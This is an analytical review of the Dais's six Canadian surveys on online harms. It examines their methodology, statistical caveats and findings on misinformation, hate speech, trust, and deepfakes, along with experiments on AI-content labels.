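# The Dais surveys of Canadians' attitudes to online harms, AI and technology regulation

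## What are the Dais surveys, and how are they carried out?

The Dais, a public policy and leadership think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, runs the Survey of Online Harms in Canada. The survey covers the harmful content people come across online, the harm they suffer there, and what they want governments and technology companies to do about it. The Dais has conducted six rounds since August 2019, each with between 2,000 and 3,000 residents of Canada.

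In the questionnaire, respondents report which platforms they use, where they get their news, and how much they trust companies including the public broadcaster CBC, TikTok and OpenAI. They also report what harmful content they see and whether anyone has targeted them personally. They mark a set of statements as true or false, and their answers give each person a score for belief in misinformation. They then answer policy questions about who is to blame for harmful content, who should fix it, and which rules for platforms they would support.

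The series began at the Leadership Lab, a think tank at Ryerson University (now Toronto Metropolitan University). *Social media giants among least-trusted companies, says Ryerson Leadership Lab research* (Roth, 2019), a news brief for the business site The Logic, described the first survey report, *Rebuilding the Public Square*, as the Lab's first project. Two more surveys followed, and *Rebuilding Canada's Public Square* (Andrey, Rand and colleagues, 2021) drew on all three to respond to a federal proposal for a law on harmful content. The fourth report, *Survey of Online Harms in Canada* (Andrey, 2023), still carried the Lab's name. The Dais published the fifth, *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2024* (Lockhart, Laghaei and Andrey, 2024), and now lists the earlier surveys as its own. The sixth and latest report is *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2025* (The Dais, 2025). Sam Andrey, the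 Dais's managing director, has led the work throughout.

### The six waves

A wave is one round of fieldwork, the period in which people answer the questions.

| Fieldwork | People | Minimum age | Pollster | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 August 2019 | 3,000 | 18 | Abacus Data | *Rebuilding the Public Square*, September 2019 |
| 14–22 May 2020 | 2,000 | 18 | Pollara | Andrey and colleagues, September 2021 |
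| 17–22 March 2021 | 2,500 | 16 | Abacus Data | Andrey and colleagues, September 2021 |
| 24–28 October 2022 | 2,022 | 16 | Pollara | Andrey, March 2023 |
| 11–22 April 2024 | 2,501 | 16 | Pollara | Lockhart and colleagues, August 2024 |
| 20–27 January 2025 | 2,502 | 16 | Pollara | The Dais, May 2025 |

The Dais dates the sixth wave to February 2025, but *The Dais (TMU) releases Sixth National Survey on Online Harms* (2025), from Pollara, the firm that did the interviewing, gives 20 to 27 January. The January dates fit better with the Dais's remark that people were answering around the time of the Los Angeles wildfires, which burned through that month, and before the trade dispute with the United States escalated. President Trump signed the order for tariffs on Canadian goods on 1 February. Pollara also mistakenly dates the series from 2018, a year before the first wave that the Dais lists.

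The years used to label the surveys can also mislead. *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2023* (Andrey, 2023), the web edition of the fourth report, is based on interviews from October 2022. In the sixth report, the Dais writes of tracking trust "since 2023" when it means those same interviews, but no fieldwork took place in 2023. It is safer to name a wave by the year in which people answered.

The survey's waves are unevenly spaced, although the Dais calls it annual on its topic page, *Online Harms*. About a year and a half separates the 2022 and 2024 waves, and nine months separate 2024 and 2025, so a rise "since the last survey" can cover very different lengths of time. No 2026 wave seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The newest figures are therefore almost two years old, which matters a good deal for anything to do with AI.

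### How the 2024 wave worked

Lockhart and colleagues give the fullest account of the method. Pollara ran the fieldwork, but the respondents came from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The panel belongs to Leger, another Canadian polling firm, which recruits members by telephone, at public events, through advertising and by referral. Leger invited a random sample of them to take this survey.

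The researchers set quotas by region, language, age and gender, so that each category closed once enough people in it had answered. Respondents filled in the questionnaire online, in English or French. They had to be at least 16 and live in Canada. They did not have to be citizens, although the reports often call them "Canadians" for short.

Respondents answered different sets of questions. Each person rated eight of the twelve proposed rules for platforms, so each rule received about 1,667 ratings. Some questions about online habits went to only 820 people. Half the sample chose among ways to challenge platforms' decisions, while the other half answered questions about the Online Harms Act (Bill C-63), which was then before the federal Parliament.

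The next step was weighting, which means counting some respondents as slightly more or less than one person so that the sample matches the census. The adjustments in 2024 were small because the quotas had already brought the sample close to the census. Women made up 49 percent of respondents and 51 percent of the weighted sample, so each woman counted as about 1.04 people. The share of people aged 60 and over went from 32 percent to 31 percent.

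Open questions let respondents who had seen false news, hate speech or a deepfake describe a recent example in their own words. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories drawn from the answers themselves, and a third person settled disagreements. The procedure is sensible, but only about six in ten of those asked gave an example, so the resulting lists of topics cover only what those people reported in the week or two when they answered.

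Two of the central measures, exposure and targeting, are easy to confuse. *Exposure* means having seen a kind of harmful content, whoever it was aimed at. Respondents choose a frequency, from a few times a day down to a few times a year or never, and anyone who chooses a few times a year or more often counts as exposed. *Targeting* means having been the victim. The 2024 questionnaire had three items on this: hate speech against a group the respondent identifies with, harassment that made the respondent fear for their safety, and intimate images shared without consent. These items cover anything that has ever happened to the respondent, so someone harassed in 2015 still counts in 2025, and the answers cannot show how many people were targeted in a given year.

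Both measures also depend on what people take the words to mean. When Andrey asked respondents in 2022 for an example of the hate speech they had seen, about a third of the examples, such as rude remarks about politicians or celebrities, might not have qualified. Reported exposure therefore records what people felt they saw rather than the number of illegal posts.

The 2024 wave included two extra sets of questions, which the Dais wrote up as separate briefs. One set covered trust in Canadian democracy, including whether votes are counted correctly and whether China tried to interfere in the 2019 and 2021 federal elections. The other covered banning mobile phones in school classrooms, and the Dais notes that people answered it before Ontario announced its new restrictions.

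### What the margin of error does and does not cover

The reports quote a margin of error of plus or minus 2 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. The figure comes from a standard formula for random samples:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of people and p is the share giving a particular answer. The margin is widest when p is one half, where it is 1.96 percentage points for n = 2,501. If researchers repeatedly drew samples in the same way, 19 in 20 would give a result within that margin of the true figure.

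The margin of error formula assumes a random sample, in which chance alone decides who is surveyed and every resident has a known probability of selection. Leger's panel does not meet this assumption, because people who never joined it had no chance of being selected. Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge that margins of error typically do not apply to online panels, and give the 2 points as the margin for a random sample of the same size. The figure therefore indicates how much the results would vary by chance, but does not measure whether panel members resemble everyone else.

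Even as a guide, the margin of error applies only to questions that the whole sample answered. By the same formula, it is 4.5 points for the 471 people who gave a view for or against the Online Harms Act. For the 33 Middle Eastern respondents in 2024 it is about 17 points, so percentages for that group are little more reliable than anecdotes. The margin is also wider when comparing two waves, because both figures have sampling error. A difference of less than about 3 points between the 2022 and 2024 samples could easily be due to chance.

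Weighting can correct the panel only for the traits that the researchers weight on. Suppose panel members in their sixties spend twice as long on Facebook as other people in their sixties. Weighting would bring their share of the sample into line with the census, but the results would still overstate how much people of that age use Facebook. This might not matter much in a survey about grocery prices, but these surveys are about life online, and the respondents signed up to fill in questionnaires on the internet. They may see more harmful content than other people, or they may be better at spotting it. The surveys include few people who are rarely online or who are comfortable in neither English nor French, and they exclude anyone under 16.

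There are few outside records to check the answers against, and the one check that Lockhart and colleagues attempt does not really work. In 2024, 13 percent of respondents said they had paid for a digital news subscription. Lockhart and colleagues describe this as similar to the number of Canadians who claimed a federal tax credit for such subscriptions in 2020, just over 300,000. But 300,000 is roughly 1 percent of Canadians aged 16 and over, and 13 percent would be more than four million people. Much of the gap may arise because the credit covers only qualifying Canadian outlets, many subscribers never claim it, and the survey question covers anyone who has ever paid. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the panel is skewed, but it can't count as evidence that the panel is sound.

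### Comparing one wave with another

Much of the interest in a survey like this is in how answers change over time, and measuring that requires asking similar samples the same questions. The later waves come much closer to doing this than the early ones.

The sampling has changed between waves. Abacus Data drew the 2019 respondents from Leger's panel and from panels on the Lucid exchange, and used Lucid again in 2021. In between, Pollara used the AskingCanadians panel. Pollara has run every wave since 2022, using Leger's panel in 2022 and 2024. The minimum age fell from 18 to 16 in 2021. Andrey and colleagues weighted the first three waves by education, age, gender and region, but education no longer appears in the published accounts of the later waves. Better-educated respondents do better on the misinformation questions, so a shift in the education mix could change some results by itself.

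The questions changed more, including the one about hate speech. Andrey reports that the share of people seeing hate speech at least a few times a month fell from 48 percent in 2019 to 41 percent in 2022. But the 2019 question was about online sources of news or political information, and the item read "something you would consider hate speech". The 2022 question was about online platforms in general, and about hate speech "that deliberately promotes hatred against an identifiable group". The second definition is narrower, so people may well have seen as much hatred as before and reported less of it. The 2021 survey, which came in between, can't show whether they did, because its exposure question covered only private messaging apps.

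According to the same report, the share of respondents who often see news they immediately suspect to be false was unchanged from 2019. But the 2019 questionnaire did not include that item. It included items on "deliberately false information" and "accidentally false information", which require respondents to make a different judgment.

The wording of several policy questions also changed. In 2019 and 2021, one question was whether government should make social media companies fix the problems they had created "in our political system"; from 2022, it referred instead to acting responsibly and reducing harmful content. Until 2022, respondents gave their view on banning bot accounts, and since then on blocking or removing them. Lockhart and colleagues note this change under their chart.

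The Dais has added and dropped other questions as the news has changed. Three of the eight misinformation statements were new in 2024, and the Dais now advises against comparing the overall score with earlier waves. Questions about ChatGPT use and exposure to deepfakes (fabricated or manipulated images and videos of people) were also added in 2024, so each series has only two data points, nine months apart. For 2025 the Dais added the social network Bluesky. The report describes Threads as new to the survey too, but it already appears in the 2024 questionnaire and results. This slip is trivial, but it is a reason to check the question wording before trusting a statement about what is new or what has changed.

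The 2022, 2024 and 2025 waves are the most comparable because they share a pollster, a minimum age and most of their core questions. The 2019 and 2021 waves are still useful where the wording stayed the same, as it did for trust in companies. The 2020 wave adds little to the trends. Andrey and colleagues chart only one result from it, on trust in organisations to keep personal data secure.

### Who pays for the surveys

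Government money has supported most of the series. The governments of Canada and Ontario supported the 2019 wave, the Royal Bank of Canada the 2020 wave, and the bank and the federal government together the 2021 wave. The federal Department of Canadian Heritage supported the 2022 and 2024 waves through its Digital Citizen Contribution Program, and it also ran the 2021 consultation on a law against harmful content. So while the federal government was trying to regulate platforms, it was helping to pay for a survey of whether people wanted it to. The researchers also took a position in the 2021 report, which makes ten recommendations for improving the government's plan.

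In a statement printed in the 2024 report, the Dais describes itself as non-partisan and says it takes money only from organisations that "enable us to undertake work independently, with full editorial control". It also names its funders in each publication. If funders did influence the surveys, it would most likely show in the choice and wording of the questions. Readers can partly check this for themselves, because Lockhart and colleagues print the whole questionnaire and put the data behind their charts online.

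## What harms do Canadians report, whom do they trust, and what has changed?

False news is the online harm that Canadians report most. In January 2025, three-quarters of respondents told the Dais that they saw news they immediately suspected was false at least a few times a year, and 71 percent said they believed a story at least that often before finding out it was false.

The share of people who ever see each harm has changed fairly little, but how often they see it has changed more clearly. In the table, the 2024 figures come from Lockhart and colleagues and the rest come from the Dais.

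| Harm seen online | At least a few times a year, 2024 | At least a few times a year, 2025 | At least a few times a week, 2022 | At least a few times a week, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news, suspected at once | 75% | 75% | 32% | 38% |
| False news, believed at first | 68% | 71% | 16% | 23% |
| Hate speech | 63% | under 67% | 22% | 27% |
| Identity fraud or impersonation | 58% | 63% | 19% | 22% |
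| Promotion of physical violence | 49% | 51% | 15% | 18% |

Much of the three-year increase in exposure that the Dais reports seems to have come in the last nine months. Lockhart and colleagues found exposure steady between October 2022 and April 2024. They read the 2024 figures for hate speech and violence as slightly continuing a decline that began in 2019, although the decline for hate speech is doubtful because the survey question changed.

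The evidence for a rise comes mostly from one jump between two waves, and the news during the later wave may have contributed to it. Pollara began interviewing for that wave on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, during the Los Angeles wildfires. US politicians featured in 22 percent of the examples of false news that people gave, twice the share in 2024, and the fires in another 6 percent. A wave in a month with less major news would help to show whether the rise is lasting.

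The examples of hate speech also change with events. In 2022, when the rapper Kanye West's remarks about Jews were in the news, Andrey found antisemitism among the most common topics. The Israel-Palestine conflict was the most common topic in 2024, with 21 percent of examples. In 2025 it was hatred of newcomers to Canada, with 18 percent of examples, up from 7 percent in 2022. Many people mentioned Indian immigrants in particular.

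### Could the rise in hate speech be chance?

A significance test can show whether a gap between two waves is larger than sampling error would normally produce. Take the people who see hate speech at least a few times a week: 22 percent of 2,022 respondents in 2022 and 27 percent of 2,502 in 2025. Suppose that nothing really changed. The best estimate of the unchanging share then comes from pooling the two waves:

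p = (0.22 × 2,022 + 0.27 × 2,502) / (2,022 + 2,502) = 0.248

The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would open between two such samples:

SE = √(p(1 − p) × (1/2,022 + 1/2,502)) = 0.0129

The rise of 5 percentage points is 3.9 times its standard error, above the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. Chance alone would produce a rise this large about once in 10,000 tries. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 7.5 points.

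Rounding adds a little uncertainty. Leadership Lab's *Four in ten Canadians are exposed to online hate speech* (2023), the press release for the 2022 wave, gives 16 percent for weekly exposure and 5 percent for daily, which add up to 21 rather than 22. Even if the gap were only 4 points, it would still be about three standard errors. Only 1,979 people answered these questions in 2022, but using that smaller sample size hardly changes the result.

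The changes in both false news items are well above the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, at 4.2 and 5.9. The rises for violence (2.7) and impersonation (2.5) are less certain, because each 3-point rise could have been only 2 points before rounding, which would fall below the threshold.

The test assumes random samples, but neither wave used one. If panel members always see more hate speech than other people, both figures are too high but the rise is still real. If the panel changed between 2022 and 2025, for instance by recruiting more heavy users of social media, the test can't detect that.

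### Who has been a target?

Far fewer people have been targets of harmful content than have seen it. In 2025, 12 percent of respondents told the Dais that they had been targets of online hate speech, 8 percent said they had suffered harassment that made them fear for their safety, and 5 percent said someone had shared intimate images of them without consent. The figures in both 2022 and 2024 were 10, 8 and 4 percent. Differences this small could come from chance and rounding, and the share of people who have ever had these experiences should change slowly anyway.

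The differences between groups are much larger. Lockhart and colleagues found in 2024 that 27 percent of 2SLGBTQ+ respondents (Two-Spirit, lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer and others) and 19 percent of people with disabilities had been targets of hate speech. Andrey found 30 and 19 percent in 2022, in groups of 172 and 233 people. Both groups were well above the national 10 percent in two separate samples of reasonable size.

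In the Dais's 2025 survey, racialized people, recent immigrants, people with disabilities and 2SLGBTQ+ people were 50 to 100 percent more likely to report being targets of hate speech. The Dais's summary applies the figure to "encountering" hate speech, and Pollara repeats this, but the gaps in seeing it are narrower. In 2024, 71 percent of visible-minority respondents had seen hate speech online, compared with 61 percent of White respondents, a relative difference of 16 percent.

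The results for single ethnic groups are much weaker. Lockhart and colleagues report that 28 percent of Middle Eastern respondents had been targets of hate speech, which is about nine of the 33 people in that group. For a share of 28 percent, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 33) = 0.153

or about 15 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 43 percent. For Jewish respondents, 43 percent of only 22 people, the margin is about 21 points, and with so few people the formula itself becomes unreliable.

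Such figures can change sharply between waves. In 2022, Andrey reported that 25 percent of Black respondents (54 people) and 24 percent of South Asian respondents (82 people) had been targets. In 2024, both figures were 14 percent. The share of people who have ever been targets could hardly fall by ten points in eighteen months, so it is more likely that the two waves happened to reach different people.

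Younger respondents are more likely than others to have experienced nearly every harm, by around 50 percent according to the Dais. In 2024, Lockhart and colleagues found that 61 percent of people under 30 had seen the promotion of violence, compared with 43 percent of those over 60. Eight percent of the younger group said their intimate images had been shared without consent, compared with 1 percent of the older group, although older people have had more years for it to happen. Men and women reported this kind of image sharing at similar rates. In 2025, women were slightly less likely than men to have been targets of hate speech.

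Age may explain some of the differences between minority groups and everyone else, since newcomers and 2SLGBTQ+ people are younger on average. The reports don't include age-adjusted rates, so it is hard to say how much.

### The misinformation index

To measure belief in false claims, the researchers ask people how much truth there is in eight statements:

- Bill Gates used the pandemic to push a vaccine containing a tracking microchip.
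- Ukrainian nationalism is a neo-Nazi movement, so Russia invaded to protect people.
- A group in Canada is trying to replace native-born Canadians with immigrants who share its politics.
- Climate change is natural and humans do not cause it.
- Natural disasters are increasing because of climate change.
- The Holocaust has been exaggerated.
- A man's looks entirely determine his success in dating, so it is settled at birth.
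- The "15-minute city", a plan to put daily needs within a short trip of home, is designed to track people and confine them to their neighbourhood.

Only the statement about natural disasters is true. For each statement, respondents choose "definitely true", "somewhat true", "somewhat not true", "definitely not true" or "don't know". A correct answer earns one point whether the respondent chose "definitely" or "somewhat", so scores run from 0 to 8. The researchers call people with 6 to 8 points the "low misinformation" group and people with 0 to 2 the "high misinformation" group, with everyone else in the middle.

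Between 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents in the low group went from 54 to 52 percent, the share in the high group from 11 to 13 percent, and the average score from 5.36 to 5.23. The Dais treats the overall change as statistically insignificant.

The main problem with the index is that it scores "don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Someone who answers "don't know" to all eight statements gets 0 and lands in the high misinformation group without believing anything false. Lockhart and colleagues found that 45 percent of people were unsure about the 15-minute city statement, more than twice the 20 percent who believed it. On Ukraine, the share who rejected the statement fell from 73 percent in 2022 to 66 percent in 2025, while "don't know" answers rose from 20 to 25 percent, accounting for most of the drop.

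Many people have never come across such claims. *Conspiratorial Claims and Institutional Distrust in Canada's Online Ecosystem* (Desblancs-Patel, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested a different set of conspiracy theories on a national sample. Between 29 and 63 percent of Canadians had heard of each one, and only a small minority endorsed them. The high misinformation group is therefore probably a mixture of committed believers and people who don't follow the news. In 2024, people who used none of the listed news sources had the lowest average score, 3.76.

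The choice of statements also affects the gap between left and right. Lockhart and colleagues found that 78 percent of people on the left identified at least six statements correctly, against 34 percent of people on the right. The widest differences were on climate, where 89 percent of the left and 49 percent of the right said that humans cause climate change. Two of the eight statements are about climate, so a respondent who misses both has to get all the others right to reach the low misinformation group. Right-leaning respondents did worse on every statement, so the climate items don't explain the whole gap, but a list with more false beliefs that are popular on the left would presumably shrink it.

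Scores also vary with where people get their news. In 2024, people who used news websites averaged 6.07 correct answers, Reddit users 5.93, Facebook users 5.00, TikTok users 4.72 and WhatsApp users 4.08. The order was similar in 2025. These averages don't establish that the news source causes the difference, although the Dais writes at one point that relying on social media "leads to" a greater chance of believing misinformation. People who get news from TikTok are much younger than those who use news websites, and younger people generally score lower. People who already distrust the mainstream media may also choose other sources.

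Andrey found that people who used Twitter for news scored above average in 2022, at 5.6 against 5.2, but below average in 2024, at 4.89 against 5.36. The cause is hard to identify because the platform may have made its users worse informed, or better-informed users may have left, and some of the statements had also changed.

### Belief in the "great replacement"

The clearest change on any single statement was in belief in the "great replacement", the conspiracy theory that a group is deliberately replacing native-born people with immigrants. The share who called it definitely or somewhat true rose from 16 percent in 2022 to 25 percent in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025, and the share who called it definitely true doubled from 5 to 10 percent. Belief that climate change is natural rose only from 22 to 25 percent over the same period.

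Most of the increase came before April 2024. The researchers link it to the wider debate about the pace of immigration to Canada. That is plausible, though some respondents may have been thinking of something milder than a plot, such as parties courting immigrant voters.

The trend is more reliable than the level, because the level depends on how the question is asked. In another 2022 poll, by Abacus Data, 37 percent of Canadians agreed with almost the same statement, according to The Writ's *On Conspiracy Theories, Canadian Exceptionalism and the Responsibility of Leaders* and Global News' *Rise of conspiracy theories shows Canada not immune from U.S. problems*. The Dais's figure that year was 16 percent. The Abacus figure counts people who agreed with the statement, while the Dais asked how true it was and offered "don't know", which a quarter of respondents chose. People also tend to agree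 with statements pollsters put to them. Any claim that "28 percent of Canadians believe in the great replacement" should therefore include the question.

### Trust in companies and news sources

Respondents rate from 1 to 9 how much they trust companies to act in the best interest of the public, with 7 to 9 counted as high trust and 1 to 3 as low trust. In 2025, the retailer Canadian Tire and CBC/Radio-Canada ranked highest, with high trust from nearly half of respondents. Meta, X (formerly Twitter), TikTok, OpenAI and Ticketmaster were near the bottom, each with high trust from no more than 20 percent.

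These ratings vary with political leaning, though less for news organisations than for most companies. People on the right generally trust companies more than people on the left do, but the CBC is an exception. In 2024, Lockhart and colleagues found that 57 percent of people on the left had high trust in it, compared with 41 percent of people on the right. In Alberta, 34 percent had high trust in the CBC, while in Quebec 64 percent had high trust in Radio-Canada, its French-language service.

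Most ratings have been stable since 2022, but low trust in X rose from 40 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025, while high trust stayed at 11 or 12 percent. The 2022 figure is close to a measure of trust before Elon Musk's takeover, because he completed the purchase of Twitter, as X was then called, on 27 October 2022, the fourth of that wave's five days of interviews.

Trust fell in the supermarket company Loblaws as well as in X, although the Dais calls X the only exception to otherwise stable trust. The share of Canadians with high trust in Loblaws fell from 34 percent in 2022 to 25 percent in 2024, and was still about a quarter in 2025.

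For news, 52 percent of respondents in 2025 named television, news websites or radio as the source they trusted most. More respondents named Facebook as their least trusted source than any other, but only 12 percent did so, and 45 percent named no source or didn't know. Respondents could also pick only sources they used for news, and more people use Facebook for news than most other platforms. The result is therefore weak evidence that Canadians trust Facebook less than, say, TikTok, which does worse than Facebook on the company ratings.

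### Confidence in elections

Canadians expressed broad confidence in democracy in response to extra questions in the 2024 wave. *Trust in Canadian Democracy* (Andrey and Lockhart, 2024) reports that 10 percent of respondents disagreed that democracy is better than any other form of government, and 14 percent disagreed that votes are counted correctly in Canadian elections. Half believed that China had tried to interfere in recent federal elections, and a third were unsure.

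Confidence in the count rose with age, from 63 percent of people under 45 to 82 percent of those over 60. Doubt was more common on the right (22 percent) than on the left (7 percent), and more common in the high misinformation group (25 percent) than in the low group (8 percent). But the two misinformation groups differed little on whether democracy is the best system.

The brief says that more than 30 percent of people with low trust in mainstream media believe that votes are counted correctly, "compared to 14% overall", but this should almost certainly read "do not believe". Fourteen percent is the share of all respondents who do not believe that votes are counted correctly, and the brief's own summary links low trust in media with less confidence in the count.

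The results by life satisfaction also seem to be swapped between the questions on democracy as a system and vote counting. For democracy as a system, Andrey and Lockhart report disagreement of 11 percent among the 1,461 people most satisfied with their lives and 19 percent among the other 1,040. Weighted by group size, these figures average 14 percent, which matches the overall result for vote counting. The figures for vote counting, 7 and 14 percent, average 10 percent, which matches the overall result for democracy. Less satisfied people are more sceptical on both questions in either case, but anyone quoting the figures would need to exchange the two pairs.

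### How Statistics Canada's results compare

Statistics Canada has asked some similar questions of a much better sample. *Shifting perceptions of misinformation in Canada* (Foran and Bilodeau, 2026) uses a spring 2025 survey that selected about 30,000 dwellings at random and covered people aged 15 and over. Nobody had to join a panel to be eligible, but the response rate was about 40 percent, so non-response could still bias the results.

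Statistics Canada found that 80 percent of Canadians saw news or information online at least monthly that they suspected was misleading, false or inaccurate. In the 2022 Dais survey, 56 percent reported seeing news at least monthly that they immediately suspected was false. Even the 2025 Dais figure, which includes people who see such news only a few times a year, was lower, at 75 percent. If Dais panel members noticed far more falsehood than other people, the Dais figures should be higher than Statistics Canada's. However, Statistics Canada's question is broader, since "misleading" covers more than "false" and the suspicion need not be immediate. Both surveys show that the experience is very common, but comparing them can't settle whether the panel is biased.

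The age patterns for seeing suspect information differ from those the Dais reports for online harms in general. Foran and Bilodeau found that just over 80 percent of people in nearly every age group up to 74 saw suspect information monthly, compared with 62 percent of those aged 75 and over. Racialized Canadians were less likely than others to report seeing it monthly (75 percent compared with 83 percent).

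Foran and Bilodeau point out that a low figure can mean either that people see less misinformation or that they notice less of it. The rise from 32 to 38 percent in the Dais surveys could likewise reflect more false news, more alert readers, or both. Angus Lockhart of the Dais told CTV News that he worries more about misinformation that people fail to recognise. The survey question about stories that people believed and later found to be false captures some of this misinformation, but it misses falsehoods they still believe.

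Statistics Canada also found that 47 percent of people thought it had become harder to tell true from false information than three years earlier, up from 44 percent in a 2023 survey. The share who were very or extremely concerned about misinformation rose from 59 to 61 percent. Foran and Bilodeau advise caution about both changes because the two surveys used different samples and methods. About 52 percent of people with a bachelor's degree said that telling true from false had become harder, compared with 40 percent of those without a high school diploma. In the Dais surveys, better-educated people score higher on the misinformation index, so finding the task harder does not seem to mean being worse at it.

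## What have the surveys found about deepfakes and generative AI?

In January 2025, 67 percent of respondents told the Dais they saw deepfakes online at least a few times a year, up from 60 percent in April 2024. The share who saw them at least a few times a week rose from 23 to 30 percent. Both increases are more than five times their standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for either.

Younger people report seeing more deepfakes. In 2024, Lockhart and colleagues found that 74 percent of people under 30 had seen one, compared with 49 percent of those over 60. Thirty-one percent of the younger group and 17 percent of the older group reported seeing them at least a few times a week. People who used Facebook, YouTube, X, TikTok or ChatGPT also reported seeing more deepfakes, though this may only mean that people who spend more time online see more of everything.

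The 2024 question covered synthetic media and "deep fake" images or videos showing people "doing or saying things that never actually happened". The Dais describes the 2025 question in similar terms and compares the two results directly, so the wording probably stayed the same.

### What do people count as a deepfake?

As with false news, people can only report fakes they noticed or suspected, so reported exposure could fall as fakes improve. For the same reason, the age gap could mean that older people see fewer deepfakes or that they recognise fewer of them.

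Many respondents also use the word "deepfake" more broadly than the survey does. In 2025, the most common examples people gave were deepfakes of celebrities (24 percent) and Canadian politicians (23 percent), which fit the survey's definition. But 12 percent of examples fell into a general category of AI images and videos, 6 percent were about the environment and 4 percent were about animals. An AI-generated picture of a bear doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't show a person. In 2024, some people described real photographs edited by hand in Photoshop or a similar tool.

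Only 4 percent of the 2025 examples involved explicit content. This figure is a poor measure of how common sexual deepfakes are, because people may not see them in public feeds or may not want to describe them to a pollster. The number of victims can't be estimated from the surveys either, because the question about intimate images shared without consent doesn't distinguish real images from fabricated ones.

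The Dais tested people's understanding more directly in a separate study in autumn 2024. Lockhart and Tessono (2025), in *Human or AI?*, asked people who said they were familiar with deepfakes to define them. About 73 percent were at least partly right, while 13 percent described misinformation in general. Of the whole sample, including those who didn't know the term, 45 percent could define a deepfake.

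### Do labels on AI-generated posts work?

The main purpose of *Human or AI?* was to test labels on AI-generated posts. Several platforms already use such labels, and most Canadians want to make them compulsory. The study had 2,472 participants aged 16 and over from Leger's panel and ran from 20 September to 21 November 2024. Participants needed a Facebook account and Chrome on a desktop computer, because the experiment ran through a browser extension.

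The extension collected the first 50 posts from each participant's Facebook feed and rebuilt the feed with two AI-generated posts added. Lockhart and Tessono randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw the added posts without a label, another saw them with a small disclaimer at the top, and the third saw a full-screen warning that hid each post until the participant dismissed the warning. Participants scrolled through the feed as they normally would and then answered questions about the two added posts.

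| Outcome | No label | Small label | Full-screen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered seeing Post A | 46% | no significant change | 39% |
| Remembered seeing Post B | 67% | no significant change | 43% |
| Said the labelling was effective | 39% | 39% | 60% |
| Said the labelling was ineffective | 37% | 39% | 21% |

The full-screen label, which covered the posts, reduced the number of people who saw them by about 15 percent for Post A and 36 percent for Post B. Among people who did see the posts, neither label significantly changed whether they thought the posts were accurate or whether they would share them. The experiment did not find that the full-screen label made people more sceptical, although the report's summary could be read that way. The label could still limit the harm from a false post by reducing its audience.

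Among people who saw no label, 39 percent still called the labelling effective, so the ratings are more useful when compared with that group's. The full-screen label scored 21 points higher than no label. The small label scored the same as no label, which suggests that many people never noticed it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the finding that labels changed neither belief nor sharing. First, it covers only people who remembered the posts. Those who clicked through a full-screen warning chose to look, and they may differ from people who scrolled past an unlabelled post, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Second, the groups of people who remembered the posts were fairly small. If the three groups were equal in size at the start, about 380 people remembered Post A without a label and about 320 with the full-screen one. With groups this small, a difference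 in belief of less than about 7 percentage points could easily fail to reach significance.

Sharing may also depend on more than belief. Compared with the oldest participants, the youngest were 18 points less likely to think Post A, about the House of Commons, was accurate but twice as likely to say they would share it. A label that only made people doubt a post might not stop them from sharing it.

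### Why do other experiments find that labels change beliefs?

Other researchers have found that simple labels affect what people believe. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 people in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts, half of them made or altered with AI. One group saw the AI posts labelled "AI-generated", another saw them labelled "Misleading", and a control group saw no labels. Participants said whether the events in the pictures had really happened. Each label lowered the perceived authenticity of the AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations.

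The Dais experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, so low statistical power probably doesn't explain why it found nothing similar. On a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, which makes an effect of that size roughly 13 points.

A more likely explanation is that the Dais participants were less likely to notice the small labels. The German participants looked at twelve posts and had to judge whether the events in them were real. The Dais participants scrolled through a long feed of familiar material, many of them quickly, and answered from memory afterwards. The questions also differed, which matters because an AI-generated illustration can accompany accurate information.

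*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) also found that labels affected belief but not willingness to share. The study randomly assigned 911 people to a control group or one of ten label designs, which varied in wording, colour, position and detail. All ten designs made people more likely to believe that an image was AI-generated, and a plain "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture had the largest effect. But the labels did not significantly change people's stated willingness to like, comment on or share the images.

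Results for text are similar. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of UK adults, half of whom saw an article labelled as AI-generated. The label made the article seem less accurate but had little other effect.

Labels can also affect how people see unlabelled posts. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that people who had seen labelled images became slightly more confident that the unlabelled ones were real, an effect about one-fifth as large as that of the labels themselves. Some platforms rely on users to declare AI content, and people who want to deceive won't declare it, so partial labelling could make their posts a little more convincing.

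None of these experiments shows what would happen on a live platform. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that survey experiments record what people say they would do, while simulated platforms can record actual behaviour, but in an artificial setting where people know they are being studied. The Dais design was more realistic than most because people saw their own feeds, but it still relied on self-reported belief and sharing.

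### Do half of Canadians see deepfakes every week?

*Human or AI?* also reports much higher exposure than the main survey. Lockhart and Tessono report that 47 percent of Canadian residents see deepfakes at least weekly, which they call double the figure from the April 2024 wave. A Dais newsletter, *2025 Survey of Online Harms Finds that Canadians Want Action* (2025), cites "nearly 1 in 2" alongside the main survey's results without explaining the difference.

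The difference between these figures is unlikely to be due to timing. The 47 percent figure is from autumn 2024, between the 23 percent of April 2024 and the 30 percent of January 2025. Exposure would have had to double in about six months and then fall by a third in about two months. The US election in November 2024 may have caused a temporary rise, but one that large is unlikely.

The sample is a better explanation, though the requirement to have a Facebook account is not enough by itself. In January 2025, 84 percent of Canadians used Facebook, so even if nobody else ever saw a deepfake, the weekly figure among Facebook users would have been only 36 percent (30 / 0.84). The requirements to use Chrome on a desktop and install a research extension probably mattered more, because people who meet them are likely to spend a lot of time online.

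The setting may also have raised the figure. Participants had just looked through a feed containing two AI-generated posts and were answering a survey about AI content, which could have reminded them of other examples.

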